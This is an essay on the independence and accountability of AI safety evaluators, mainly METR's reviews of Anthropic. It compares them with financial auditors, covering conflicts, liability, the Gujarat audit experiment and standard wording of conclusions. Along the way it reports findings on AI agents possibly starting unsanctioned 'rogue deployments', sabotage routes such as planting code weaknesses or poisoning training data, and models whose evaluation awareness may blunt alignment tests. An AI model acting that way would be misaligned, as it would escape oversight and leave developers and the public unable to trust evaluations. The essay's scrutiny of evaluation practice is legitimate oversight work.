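METR had more editorial freedom in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) than in its previous engagements, but the report still describes ways in which METR's need to stay on good terms with the companies affected its work.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR assessment of whether AI agents used inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going.

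METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved what non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report on all four. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response to their comments. The published conclusion was still unflattering to the companies. METR found that their agents plausibly could have started small rogue deployments but couldn't have made them highly robust.

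Each company could also leave silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. A company with bad results has the most reason to leave, so the companies that stayed to the end may look better than the group that started. METR's report names only the four participants, so a reader wouldn't know if a fifth had started and withdrawn. By contrast, a listed company that dismisses its auditor halfway through an audit has to announce it.

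METR offered the silent exit because it relies on good relationships with the companies, and it acknowledges that this reliance also affected smaller decisions. It had "a relatively high bar" for pushing back on redactions. It disclosed redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and the companies removed some interesting supporting details without any note in the text. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment.

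Some of this is ordinary good practice, since an auditor would also leave out an accusation it couldn't support. But METR decided what was relevant and defensible while it needed the companies' goodwill, and neither METR nor its readers can be sure that it would have decided the same way about a company it never expected to deal with again. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing in its account suggests that they are wrong.

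Accounting rules require that an auditor be honest and that a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would believe the auditor could be impartial. The Frontier Risk Report may well meet the first requirement, but by METR's own account it would have difficulty meeting the second. Very few organisations publish such an account of themselves, though, and a board would be foolish to prefer an evaluator that was under the same pressures but did not disclose them.

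### Jobs, friends and shared beliefs

The developer's four powers don't cover every threat to independence. People also move between developers and evaluators, and many of them know one another.

METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in its reports. Bak-Coleman found in METR's own disclosures that one evaluator on its assessment of AI's effect on research at Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. AEF-1's question is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor, so METR could correctly answer no. An audit firm would have had to remove that evaluator from the team. Bak-Coleman also found that a contributor to the Frontier Risk Report had worked at OpenAI, which the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention.

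Recent employees often know best where to look, and a field this small can't do without them. A cooling-off rule like the auditors' would be a heavy burden because it would exclude them. Asking everyone to declare their jobs for the past four years, as the journal *PNAS* does, would be a much smaller one, and evaluators can easily avoid discussing jobs with the developer during an evaluation. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and "cool off periods" among its protocols, so the company seems to accept part of this.

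Conflicts of interest can also bias an evaluator against the developer. Goodfire, one of the four organisations in OpenAI's programme, took an investment from Anthropic in 2025. If Anthropic still holds its stake, a competitor of OpenAI part-owns one of OpenAI's assessors. OpenAI's board might then worry that Goodfire's report was too harsh.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges argues that an accountant in this position would probably have to step aside. The comparison is somewhat too strong, because accounting rules mainly cover money, close relatives and former colleagues in key jobs, and do not restrict most friendships. Physical closeness is still a concern, because embedded evaluators will work in much the same way as Arthur Andersen's team, which had permanent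 offices in Enron's headquarters.

Critics also object to the evaluators' shared outlook. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and has funded much of the work on AI risk. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds the same charities and people recurring across the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members. The direction of any bias is hard to predict, because funders who fear a catastrophe might welcome alarming results, while friends at a developer might hope for reassuring ones. For a board, the more practical worry is that when several evaluators agree, their opinions may not be independent of each other.

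### The Gujarat experiment

Nobody has run an experiment on how these arrangements affect AI evaluations. The best evidence on what happens when the inspected party chooses and pays the inspector comes from factories in western India.

Gujarat required plants that might pollute heavily to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported them to the state regulator. The regulator certified the auditors, but each plant chose and paid its own. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the new system and left the other 240 under the existing one.

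In the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and the auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust from their chimneys. The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. The auditors' readings tended to be just below the limit, as one would expect if they were choosing numbers to keep their clients out of trouble.

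Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Firms that audited plants in both groups at the same time were also more truthful about those in the treatment group, so the improvement didn't come merely from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. In response, plants in the treatment group cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, or a fifth of the typical spread in the readings.

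The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The size of the effect probably wouldn't carry over to AI, because many Gujarati plants seem to have been buying a certificate as cheaply as they could, whereas people often join METR or Apollo Research because they are worried about AI. But good intentions don't remove the incentive, and the experiment shows how much an incentive can distort the work of a whole profession, even one with certificates and formal rules.

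### What a small field could copy

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. Developers could pay into a common fund in proportion to their revenue or their spending on computing, and someone else could choose which evaluators to fund. Anthropic has said it would prefer pooled funding, and the open letter's signatories want funding that would continue after an unflattering report. A fund would most help evaluators that charge fees. METR already has its own money but depends on developers for access, and a fund would do little to reduce that dependence.

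Random assignment requires interchangeable auditors, and AI evaluators aren't interchangeable. An expert in virology can't replace an expert in scheming, and for some questions there may be only two or three qualified teams in the world. Someone other than the developer's managers could still choose the evaluator. A board committee could appoint one, as an audit committee appoints an auditor, or an outside body could assign one from a short list and let the developer object only for stated reasons. Regular rotation would be difficult with so few teams, and it would lose the knowledge that makes a second year's assessment better than the first. Changing only the lead evaluator, as audit firms change the lead partner, would preserve more of that knowledge.

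Re-checks look more promising. A second team could rerun a random sample of the first team's tests and reread a sample of the transcripts. This would need far fewer people than two full evaluations, and the first team would work more carefully if it knew that somebody might check. Re-checks would suit measurements, such as the share of runs in which a model cheated, better than judgements, because two careful teams can disagree about whether a risk is "low" and have no measurement to settle it. Paying evaluators for accuracy has the same limitation.

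The new system in Gujarat also relied on the state requiring audits, so a plant that disliked its assigned auditor couldn't decline to have one. AI evaluators mostly lack such a mandate. Even if a developer paid into a common fund and accepted whichever evaluator the fund chose, it could still decide what that evaluator saw, and the second team would need the developer's permission to check the first team's work.

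## Professional liability and discipline

A second team could catch careless work, but the evaluator must also stand to lose something if its work is bad, which is the fourth condition in the argument. Auditors can lose money, their licence and occasionally the whole firm, though fewer people can recover money from them than most readers of accounts would guess.

### Who can sue an auditor

The client has the easiest claim against an auditor because their contract requires reasonable care. It can sue for losses that a careful audit would have prevented. When Colonial Bank failed in 2009 after a long mortgage fraud, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation took over the bank's claims and sued its auditor, PwC. A judge ordered PwC to pay $625 million in 2018, and the two sides settled for $335 million the next year.

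Lenders and investors usually have no contract with the auditor. New York's highest court dealt with one such lender in *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931). The accounting firm Touche, Niven had certified a balance sheet showing that Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer, had a net worth of about $1 million. Stern was insolvent, and about $700,000 of the customer debts it reported were fictitious. Touche had supplied 32 copies of the certified balance sheet, knowing that Stern would show them to lenders but not knowing which lenders. Ultramares lent Stern money and lost it, and a jury awarded Ultramares about $187,000 for Touche's negligence.

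The court overturned the award. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that auditors would otherwise face liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Ultramares could still sue for fraud, and Cardozo allowed that gross negligence might be evidence of it, but ordinary carelessness wasn't enough. Some American states still stay close to *Ultramares*, while many follow the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, which extends the auditor's duty to a limited group that the auditor knows will receive the report.

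The House of Lords was about as strict in *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990). Caparo had bought shares in Fidelity, an electrical goods company, then bought more after reading its audited accounts and eventually took it over. Caparo alleged that the accounts showed a profit of £1.3 million when Fidelity had really lost more than £400,000. The Lords decided that a company audit is meant to let shareholders as a body supervise the directors, not to help anyone choose investments. The auditor therefore owed Caparo no duty of care, either as a bidder or as an existing shareholder buying more.

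A company's board is much better placed to hold an evaluator liable than the plaintiffs in *Ultramares* and *Caparo* were to hold the auditors liable, because the company is the evaluator's client. If the contract says that directors commissioned the evaluation to help them decide on a launch, the evaluator can hardly claim it didn't know who would rely on its work. The narrow duty of care mostly hurts outsiders, such as a hospital that buys the model after reading a reassuring report.

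### Fines and loss of licence

Regulators can punish an auditor before anyone has lost money. The PCAOB, whose inspections find many deficient audits, can fine firms and bar them from auditing listed companies. In 2024 it fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million after staff shared answers to internal training tests and the firm misled investigators about it. The same year, the SEC permanently suspended BF Borgers, a small American firm whose deficient audits had gone into more than 1,500 filings, and its clients had to find new auditors.

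Arthur Andersen suffered the largest penalty. In 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice because staff had destroyed Enron documents, and it stopped auditing listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then almost nothing remained of the firm. Since then, only four firms have been able to audit most of the largest companies, and a regulator would hesitate to close one of them. The threat of closure is therefore probably most believable for smaller firms.

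### What an evaluator can lose

AI evaluators had no comparable licence or inspector in January 2026, when *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) called for both. The closest thing to a professional body is the AI Evaluator Forum. METR itself filled in the Forum's AEF-1 checklist for its Frontier Risk Report, which left an outside critic to point out an omission.

People can still sue an evaluator under ordinary law, but their case would be harder to prove than one against an auditor. A court can compare an auditor's work with hundreds of pages of standards, whereas someone suing an evaluator would first have to establish what a competent evaluator does. METR's lack of a fee may also matter, because the Restatement's rule on careless information covers people acting in the course of their business or profession, or in a transaction where they have a financial interest.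 A court might well count evaluation as METR's profession, but METR's lawyers could dispute that.

Developers' own legal claims against evaluators depend on the contracts between them. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant non-public access under custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. So outsiders generally can't tell whether a developer has agreed to cap or waive its claims.

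METR's warnings also differ from an auditor's. British auditors commonly include a paragraph accepting responsibility only to the company and its members as a body, to guard against claims from parties like Caparo. METR's November assessment opens with a statement on redactions, and METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In earlier reports, METR warned readers not to treat its work as formal oversight or a compliance check. These warnings help readers judge how far to trust the conclusions, which makes them more useful to a director than the auditors' paragraph, but they don't establish who is entitled to hold METR responsible for those conclusions.

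For now, evaluators mainly risk their reputation, and METR clearly takes care to protect its own. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on automated research, it published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, and promised another update if later changes to the report materially affected its opinions. METR made this commitment voluntarily, whereas auditing standards impose a related duty on auditors who learn of a problem after signing.

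The threat of losing funding or access is a less reliable form of discipline. Donors who care about catastrophic risk might stop funding an evaluator if they found out it had been careless. Developers are more likely to withdraw access over a harsh report than a careless one.

### Section 11 and Anthropic's share sale

American law makes a large exception to the auditor's narrow duty when a company first sells shares to the public. Before the sale, the company files a registration statement with the SEC. If it contains a materially false or misleading claim, Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers of the shares sue the company, its directors, the banks that sell the shares, and any named expert, such as the auditor. Buyers generally don't have to prove that they read the registration statement or that the expert was negligent. To avoid liability, the expert has to prove that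 it investigated reasonably and had good grounds for believing what it said. The expert is liable only for its own part of the registration statement.

Under the Act, experts include accountants, engineers, appraisers and anyone else "whose profession gives authority" to a statement. Mining companies often name geologists as experts. METR could plausibly qualify, though no court seems to have decided whether an AI evaluator does.

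Nobody becomes an expert without agreeing to it. A company that quotes or summarises an expert's report as the expert's own view must file the expert's written consent. Under SEC staff guidance, the need for consent depends on who is making the statement. A company that writes "METR concluded that our progress has doubled" needs METR's consent because it is attributing the statement to METR. It doesn't need consent to write "we concluded that our progress has doubled", even if it relied partly on METR's work.

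Anthropic's filings show how a company can take the second course. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, and METR published its assessment on 5 November. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that applies if the company observes or expects AI to contribute substantially to doubling its pace of progress. In an amendment on 10 November, Anthropic disclosed that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold" (quoted in Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). It based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress.

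That wording makes the determination Anthropic's own, and none of the passages Zinner quotes attributes it to METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the original filing that Anthropic will go ahead with embedded evaluators, but describing that arrangement doesn't attribute a finding to them either. An evaluator would become a named expert only if Anthropic attributed part of the filing, or a report used in it, to the evaluator and filed the evaluator's consent. Given the wording about the threshold, an investor who thought the determination was false could sue Anthropic, its directors and the banks under Section 11, but not METR. An investor who bought the shares after reading METR's report on its website would be in much the same position as Ultramares.

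METR would have been unwise to agree to anything more. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a sale of 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, or about $61 billion at the middle of the range. If a false statement by METR reduced the value of those shares by 1%, buyers could claim around $610 million. That is more than eight times the roughly $71 million in commitments METR raised in the six months to August.

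In *Omnicare* (2015), however, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't false under Section 11 merely because it turns out to be wrong. The opinion can still mislead if the speaker omits facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. An evaluator that consented to appear in a filing would therefore have to be very careful about redactions. METR's practice of listing what it can't discuss would probably help, but it might not be enough if the omitted evidence contradicted the evaluator's opinion.

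### Whether liability improves the work

The case for liability is that people take more care when mistakes cost them money, and that readers can more easily believe a professional who accepts that cost. Anthropic's filings offer a small piece of evidence for the first claim. According to Zinner, the original filing warned that Anthropic might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred, and a version filed a week later added that this had already happened. Zinner found no announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page that it had met the threshold. Anthropic therefore disclosed more in the document that exposed it to lawsuits than through its usual channels. Liability may not be the whole reason, since Anthropic was also dealing with the SEC and METR at the time, and its data may have changed.

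Accounting researchers have much better evidence, although it is mixed. *Litigation Risk, Audit Quality, and Audit Fees* (Venkataraman, Weber and Willenborg, 2008) compared audits from before companies went public, when Section 11 applied, with audits of later accounts under the looser rules for ordinary trading. Under Section 11, audited profits were more conservative and fees were higher. *State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting* (Anantharaman, Pittman and Wans, 2016) found that auditors were more likely to warn that a struggling company might fail if the company was based in a state with broader liability to outsiders.

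An auditor can avoid blame by warning about every company, so more caution doesn't necessarily mean more accuracy. *Bankruptcies, Audit Reports, and the Reform Act* (Geiger and Raghunandan, 2001) measures accuracy more directly by looking only at companies that went bankrupt. After Congress made shareholder lawsuits harder in 1995, auditors were less likely to have warned of a bankruptcy beforehand. Other things changed in those years too, but the decline is what we would expect if liability had been keeping auditors honest.

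British evidence fits the theory less well. From 2001, accounting firms there could become limited liability partnerships, which protect the personal wealth of partners who weren't at fault. *The Consequences of Protecting Audit Partners' Personal Assets from the Threat of Liability* (Lennox and Li, 2012) found no sign that audits got worse at the firms that switched. The firms themselves could still lose a great deal, so this is little evidence of what would happen if liability were removed altogether.

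Reputation can discipline auditors even where lawsuits are rare. *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation* (Skinner and Srinivasan, 2012) examines ChuoAoyama, a Japanese audit firm where some partners had helped the cosmetics company Kanebo falsify its accounts. Investors in Japan seldom sued auditors, yet many clients left ChuoAoyama as doubts about its work grew. This supports the view that a nonprofit evaluator with only its reputation to lose will be careful. But ChuoAoyama's clients left after investigators had exposed the fraud, and nobody routinely looks for an AI evaluator's mistakes.

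Inspection also seems to help. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those in countries whose governments refused to allow it. The auditors subject to inspection gave more warnings that clients might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls.

The premise about accountability therefore holds in a weaker form. Evaluators could probably be accountable without the threat of lawsuits if someone competent checked their files and could penalize bad work. At present they face very little review or risk of penalty, so the condition isn't met.

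### The costs of making evaluators liable

Fear of lawsuits might make evaluators' reports less useful. A lawyer preparing METR for Section 11 liability would probably have deleted its guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company's July models hadn't crossed its early warning threshold, although METR called it plausible that they had. A director benefits from hearing both that possibility and the researchers' doubts, but an evaluator worried about being sued might publish neither.

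Small nonprofits might also stop evaluating models rather than accept liability. In July 2010, Congress repealed an SEC rule that had exempted credit rating agencies from expert liability. The agencies, which are far richer than these nonprofits, refused to let companies include their ratings in registration statements. SEC rules required those ratings in many filings for asset-backed bonds, so new issues stalled, and within days SEC staff allowed companies to leave the ratings out. METR is unlikely to accept Section 11 liability for work it does for free when the agencies wouldn't accept it for opinions they sold every day.

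The hardest problem with relying on liability is that an evaluator can't pay more than it has. Suppose extra checking costs an evaluator $2 million and reduces the chance of a disastrous mistake from 5% to 2%. If the mistake would cost the evaluator $100 million, the checking saves it $3 million on average, which justifies the expense. But if the evaluator has only $20 million, the checking saves it just $600,000 on average, and a purely self-interested evaluator would skip it. The gap between the harm and what the evaluator can pay widens as the possible harm grows, and the damage from a pandemic would exceed the assets of any evaluator or accounting firm.

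Some countries limit auditors' liability because auditors can't cover every loss. Germany, for example, caps it at €16 million for ordinary negligence in the audit of a listed company. An evaluator could similarly agree to pay for losses caused by its carelessness, up to a fixed amount. Liability up to even a modest cap would give the evaluator's managers a reason to check the work, but it would do much less to compensate people harmed in a serious accident.

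### Insurance, accreditation and legal protection

An evaluator could test an AI system against a standard, and an insurer, which has the money the evaluator lacks, could cover some of the losses if a certified system caused harm. The start-up AIUC already offers this arrangement for AI agents. Because the insurer has to pay claims, it has a good reason to reject sloppy evaluations. The premium also puts a price on the risk, which directors may find easier to use than a rating of "low".

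However, an insurer only covers losses up to the policy's limit. Under a $50 million policy, it pays the same for an accident that costs $100 million as for a catastrophe that costs $100 billion, so it has no extra reason to prevent the catastrophe. Insurers also set prices from past claims, and there are none for the worst AI risks. Many customers use the same model, so one flaw could produce thousands of claims at once. Insurers have been asking to exclude AI risks, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to approve or reject those requests quickly. Insurance-backed certification therefore looks promising for everyday failures, such as an agent deleting a customer's files, but weak for the risks that worry boards most.

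Accreditation works differently, because an accrediting body can act before anyone is harmed. Brundage and colleagues propose tiered certification, with endorsements for particular specialities. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could revoke accreditation and would set standards subject to government approval. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who would presumably have to submit to this body. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) also makes a commercial case, arguing that a credible audit market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

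Certification alone doesn't ensure accurate reports. Gujarat's regulator had certified the auditors who wrongly passed so many plants, and they reported more truthfully only under a wider reform that included random re-checks. An AI accreditor would likewise need to check evaluators' work by reading their files, but these contain developers' secrets, so access would require the developers' agreement or a law. The accreditor might also standardise methods too early, since testers have yet to work out how to deal with models that can detect when they are being tested. If only the existing evaluators could meet the standard, the shortage of qualified teams would get worse.

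Legal protection for evaluators mostly concerns liability for the testing itself, not for careless work. Someone who probes a model's safeguards may break the developer's terms of use, or even laws against hacking, and the threat of legal action could stop useful work. A "safe harbour" would protect people who test in good faith, but a badly drafted one could also excuse careless evaluators. Brundage and colleagues want the protection to depend on following established best practices and to avoid leaving a gap in liability. That will be difficult while so few practices are established. A legislature could avoid much of the problem by barring prosecutions and developers' lawsuits over the testing itself, while still letting a board sue an evaluator it hired if the work was careless.

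## The form of the conclusion: findings, reviews and opinions

Even a careful evaluator with a lot to lose can write a conclusion that a board finds unclear. The fifth condition in the argument is that different readers interpret the conclusion the same way, and auditors try to meet it by using fixed wording. A director who reads "qualified" in an audit report knows at once that something is wrong and can ask about it. The absence of the word is also informative, because an auditor who finds a material problem has to modify the opinion unless management fixes the problem.

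Evaluators have no shared vocabulary like this. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in October 2025, it graded the reasoning and evidence behind each claim. The grade "Non-critical" meant that METR had found at least one significant issue, but none that significantly affected the main conclusion. A director skimming the table could easily take it to mean all was well. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR instead assessed whether AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. That scheme suits the question, but its results are hard to compare with the grades in the earlier review.

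Even "review" is ambiguous. To an accountant, it means an engagement with limited assurance. METR uses the word for anything from reading a single document to two months of questions. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report includes a review by Claude, its own AI model.

The words for levels of risk are also imprecise. In 2025 Anthropic claimed that the risk of sabotage by its models was "very low but not negligible". METR agreed in its executive summary that the risk was "low", and later in the same document that it was "very low". The difference probably didn't matter much at the time, but in August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic now uses the two phrases for different levels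 of risk, so a reader comparing the reviews has to work out which level METR meant.

### Five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. These reviews are probably the closest thing in AI to a series of audit reports on one company.

| Review | Anthropic's claim | METR's conclusion | Nearest audit form |
|---|---|---|---|
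| October 2025, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Sabotage risk is very low but not negligible | Agrees | Clean opinion |
| March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 | Risk from misaligned actions is very low but not negligible | Agrees, but finds several supporting claims weak | Clean opinion |
| May 2026, automated research | Catastrophic risk is very low | Agrees, but finds the report's evidence inadequate | Clean opinion on the claim, adverse opinion on the support for it |
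| October 2026, misalignment | Risk is low | Agrees, but questions the methodology | Limited-assurance review |
| November 2026, automated research | Risk is low, and the early warning threshold has not been met | Agrees about the risk, but thinks models had plausibly crossed the threshold | Clean opinion with a stated uncertainty, or a qualified opinion |

METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk in all five reviews, so a director who asked only whether METR agreed would have missed nearly everything that distinguishes them.

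In an October 2025 report, Anthropic listed nine ways in which a model could commit sabotage, such as planting weaknesses in code or poisoning the training data of later models. The report also made three general claims about Opus 4, including that the model was unreliable at complex tasks. METR read the unredacted report, an internal review by another Anthropic team, and samples of the data behind the company's alignment tests.

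METR also checked the company's answers. Anthropic first told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, to check whether theirs would match. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

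Anthropic changed the report in response to the criticism. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the published version lists nine minor and three significant ones, some of them new.

An auditor would have had trouble signing METR's conclusion, although it looks like a clean opinion. METR couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the difference in effective computing power that went into two models, although it considered this information material to its assessment. An auditor in that position would need other evidence or would have to qualify the opinion. METR also agreed that the risk would be low for other models within the report's stated scope, including future ones, whereas auditors don't give opinions on future accounts.

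In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, METR could add evidence of its own, including its measurement of the model's time horizon and early results from unreleased tests. Its main disagreement was about how much Anthropic's alignment assessment could detect. METR thought the model's awareness of being evaluated might have weakened the results, and it knew of some mildly misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed. Anthropic sent METR a revised report on 3 March, and METR reviewed that version too.

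METR would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model hadn't already been public for weeks without major incidents. Auditors also use later events as evidence. For example, a customer who pays in January helps to show that the debt recorded in December was real. But a few weeks without incident are weak evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe. If the chance of one were 1 in 1,000 each month, about 999 of every 1,000 months would pass without one. A board deciding whether to launch the model also couldn't have used this evidence, because METR published the review five weeks after Anthropic released the model.

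**October 2026.** Jurkovic and colleagues call their review of the misalignment section "relatively lightweight" and say they based it solely on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic's feedback led to only minor changes in the review. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sums up the result as METR questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low.

METR read one document, which is less than an accountant does even in a limited-assurance review. After such a review, an accountant would write only that nothing had come to their attention to suggest a problem. METR therefore used stronger wording than an accountant would, with less evidence. To its credit, it stated the limits of the work at the top of the page.

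In November 2026, for the section on automated research, METR had the private report and extensive internal data from its much longer assessment of acceleration at Anthropic. It agreed that the risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

The rules on going concern suggest how an auditor might have handled this. If a company might fail and its accounts explain this properly, the auditor gives a clean opinion and adds a section highlighting the uncertainty. If they don't, the auditor must give a qualified or adverse opinion. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic said in its public August report that it hadn't met the threshold but was less confident of this. In the private version, Brinsa reports, it said a speed-up of more than a factor of two was plausible. An auditor would probably have asked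 for clearer public wording or qualified the opinion.

Anthropic changed its position within days, although nothing shows that the review was the reason. Zinner reports that Anthropic had written in an earlier amendment to its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said it didn't believe that model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold.

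Zinner points out that the last two statements can both be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company expects its research to go. METR's conclusion was about the models of mid-July. A director who heard all three in one week could reasonably have thought that one was wrong. If each had followed a standard form that named the models, the date and the test, the director could have seen why they did not conflict.

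### Agreeing with a claim and accepting the argument for it

In May, METR came to different conclusions about Anthropic's claim and about the argument for it. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low, but it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and because nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field.

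The report's evidence included a survey of Anthropic staff about their use of the model. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because it had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse, and its questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which can matter in a survey this small.

METR's more important criticism was that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it. Six months later, this speedup was the main point in dispute. A director who noted in May only that METR agreed would have missed the best available clue to the next problem.

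METR updated its review to account for changes Anthropic planned to make to the report, but still found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

Auditors face the same situation. Suppose a company's inventory records are unreliable, but the auditor counts everything in the warehouse and finds the total is right. The accounts are fair, so the auditor can give a clean opinion on them. But for large companies listed in the United States, the auditor also gives an opinion on the controls over financial reporting. If those controls have a material weakness, that opinion is adverse, even if every figure in the accounts is correct.

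A board should care about the second opinion because it will depend on the records again next month, when the auditor isn't there to count. Similarly, managers will reuse the methods in a developer's risk argument for the next model, and even if the conclusion is right this time, it may not be next time. METR already collects most of what two separate conclusions would need. In its October 2025 review, METR gave separate grades for the evidence, the reasoning and its agreement with each claim, and in March and May it discussed evidence and reasoning under separate headings.

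### What the reviews have started to share

Redaction statements have developed furthest. In 2025 Anthropic asked METR to judge its redactions by four criteria: their scope, the reasons given for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether any redaction was material to METR's disagreements with the report. METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction in the public version. That confirmation may be the most audit-like finding in the five reviews, because METR could compare two texts, and anyone else with both would get the same answer.

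By November 2026, METR had published two new documents on Anthropic, a review of the risk report and an acceleration assessment. Both open with almost the same paragraph about Anthropic's right to redact and METR's right to say so. In the review, METR then states that it has described all the redactions that were important to its conclusions. In the assessment, it instead warns that the redactions were heavy. Because the surrounding text is so similar, the warning is hard to miss, like "except for" in an audit opinion.

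The reviews from October 2025 to May 2026 also have an appendix that explains what METR asked for and how the company answered. An auditor keeps most of this information in private files, so METR's readers learn more about the review process than shareholders learn about an audit.

In March and May, METR published paired reviews, one of Anthropic's original text and one of the revised text. METR recommends the review of the original, which shows how the report looked before METR helped to improve it. Shareholders, by contrast, never see the draft accounts that an auditor sent back. The weakness is that an auditor gives an opinion on one exact set of accounts, while METR expected the final public text to resemble the revision "in content, though not necessarily in exact wording".

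METR staff contributed to two reporting standards. STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) sets out what developers should disclose to show that their own tests were rigorous. When METR described it in late 2025, it focused on chemical and biological weapons. AEF-1 covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. A director could use the two standards to question the quality of a test and the conditions under which an outsider did the work. As METR describes them, they standardise what readers are told about an evaluation but leave the wording of the conclusion to the evaluator.

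### A draft conclusion

A limited-assurance conclusion on the threshold claim that METR reviewed in November could read:

> We examined management's statement that, on 15 July 2026, no model listed in the Risk Report had reached the threshold for automated research defined in [named standard]. Based on the work described below, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe this statement is materially wrong under that standard. We give no conclusion on later models or on the likelihood of a catastrophe.

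METR couldn't have signed this in November, since it thought it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner who finds a sign that a statement may be wrong has to keep working until they can decide whether it is. More work might not have settled the question, because METR had already studied extensive internal data and part of the difficulty was how to measure the acceleration at all. If it hadn't, the practitioner would have had to qualify the conclusion or decline to give one. A board would notice either of these sooner than the word "plausible" in an executive summary.

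The draft covers the threshold and leaves out Anthropic's broader claim that the risk was low. METR was willing to agree with the broader claim, but nobody could give formal assurance on it without a definition of "low". Before anyone could sign even the narrower conclusion, the following would have to exist:

- a statement from management that names the models, the date and the threshold
- a public definition of the threshold, including the baseline and the measure of progress, precise enough for two reviewers to get similar answers
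- an agreed meaning of "material", such as an error big enough to move a model across the threshold
- minimum procedures for the work, and a file that an inspector could check afterwards
- a right to the evidence the reviewer asks for, with any refusal reflected in the conclusion
- a final text of the risk report that nobody changes after the reviewer signs
- someone other than management to commission the work and receive the result

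The definition is the hardest item. METR's estimates of the acceleration varied so much with its assumptions that a threshold of two means little until somebody specifies which assumptions to use. The last item is much easier. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who elect some of its directors. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust may request an external review of the report but hadn't done so for the August one. He thinks it should at least request one next time.

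### The case against a one-line verdict

Many evaluators would object that a standard verdict hides the uncertainty that matters most. METR's first review supports this objection. One of the three significant issues METR raised in October 2025 was that evaluation awareness might have affected Anthropic's alignment tests more than the company thought. METR didn't think this changed the conclusion for Opus 4, partly because the model's capabilities were limited. A one-line clean opinion would have left the issue out. About three months later, evaluation awareness was a main reason Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6.

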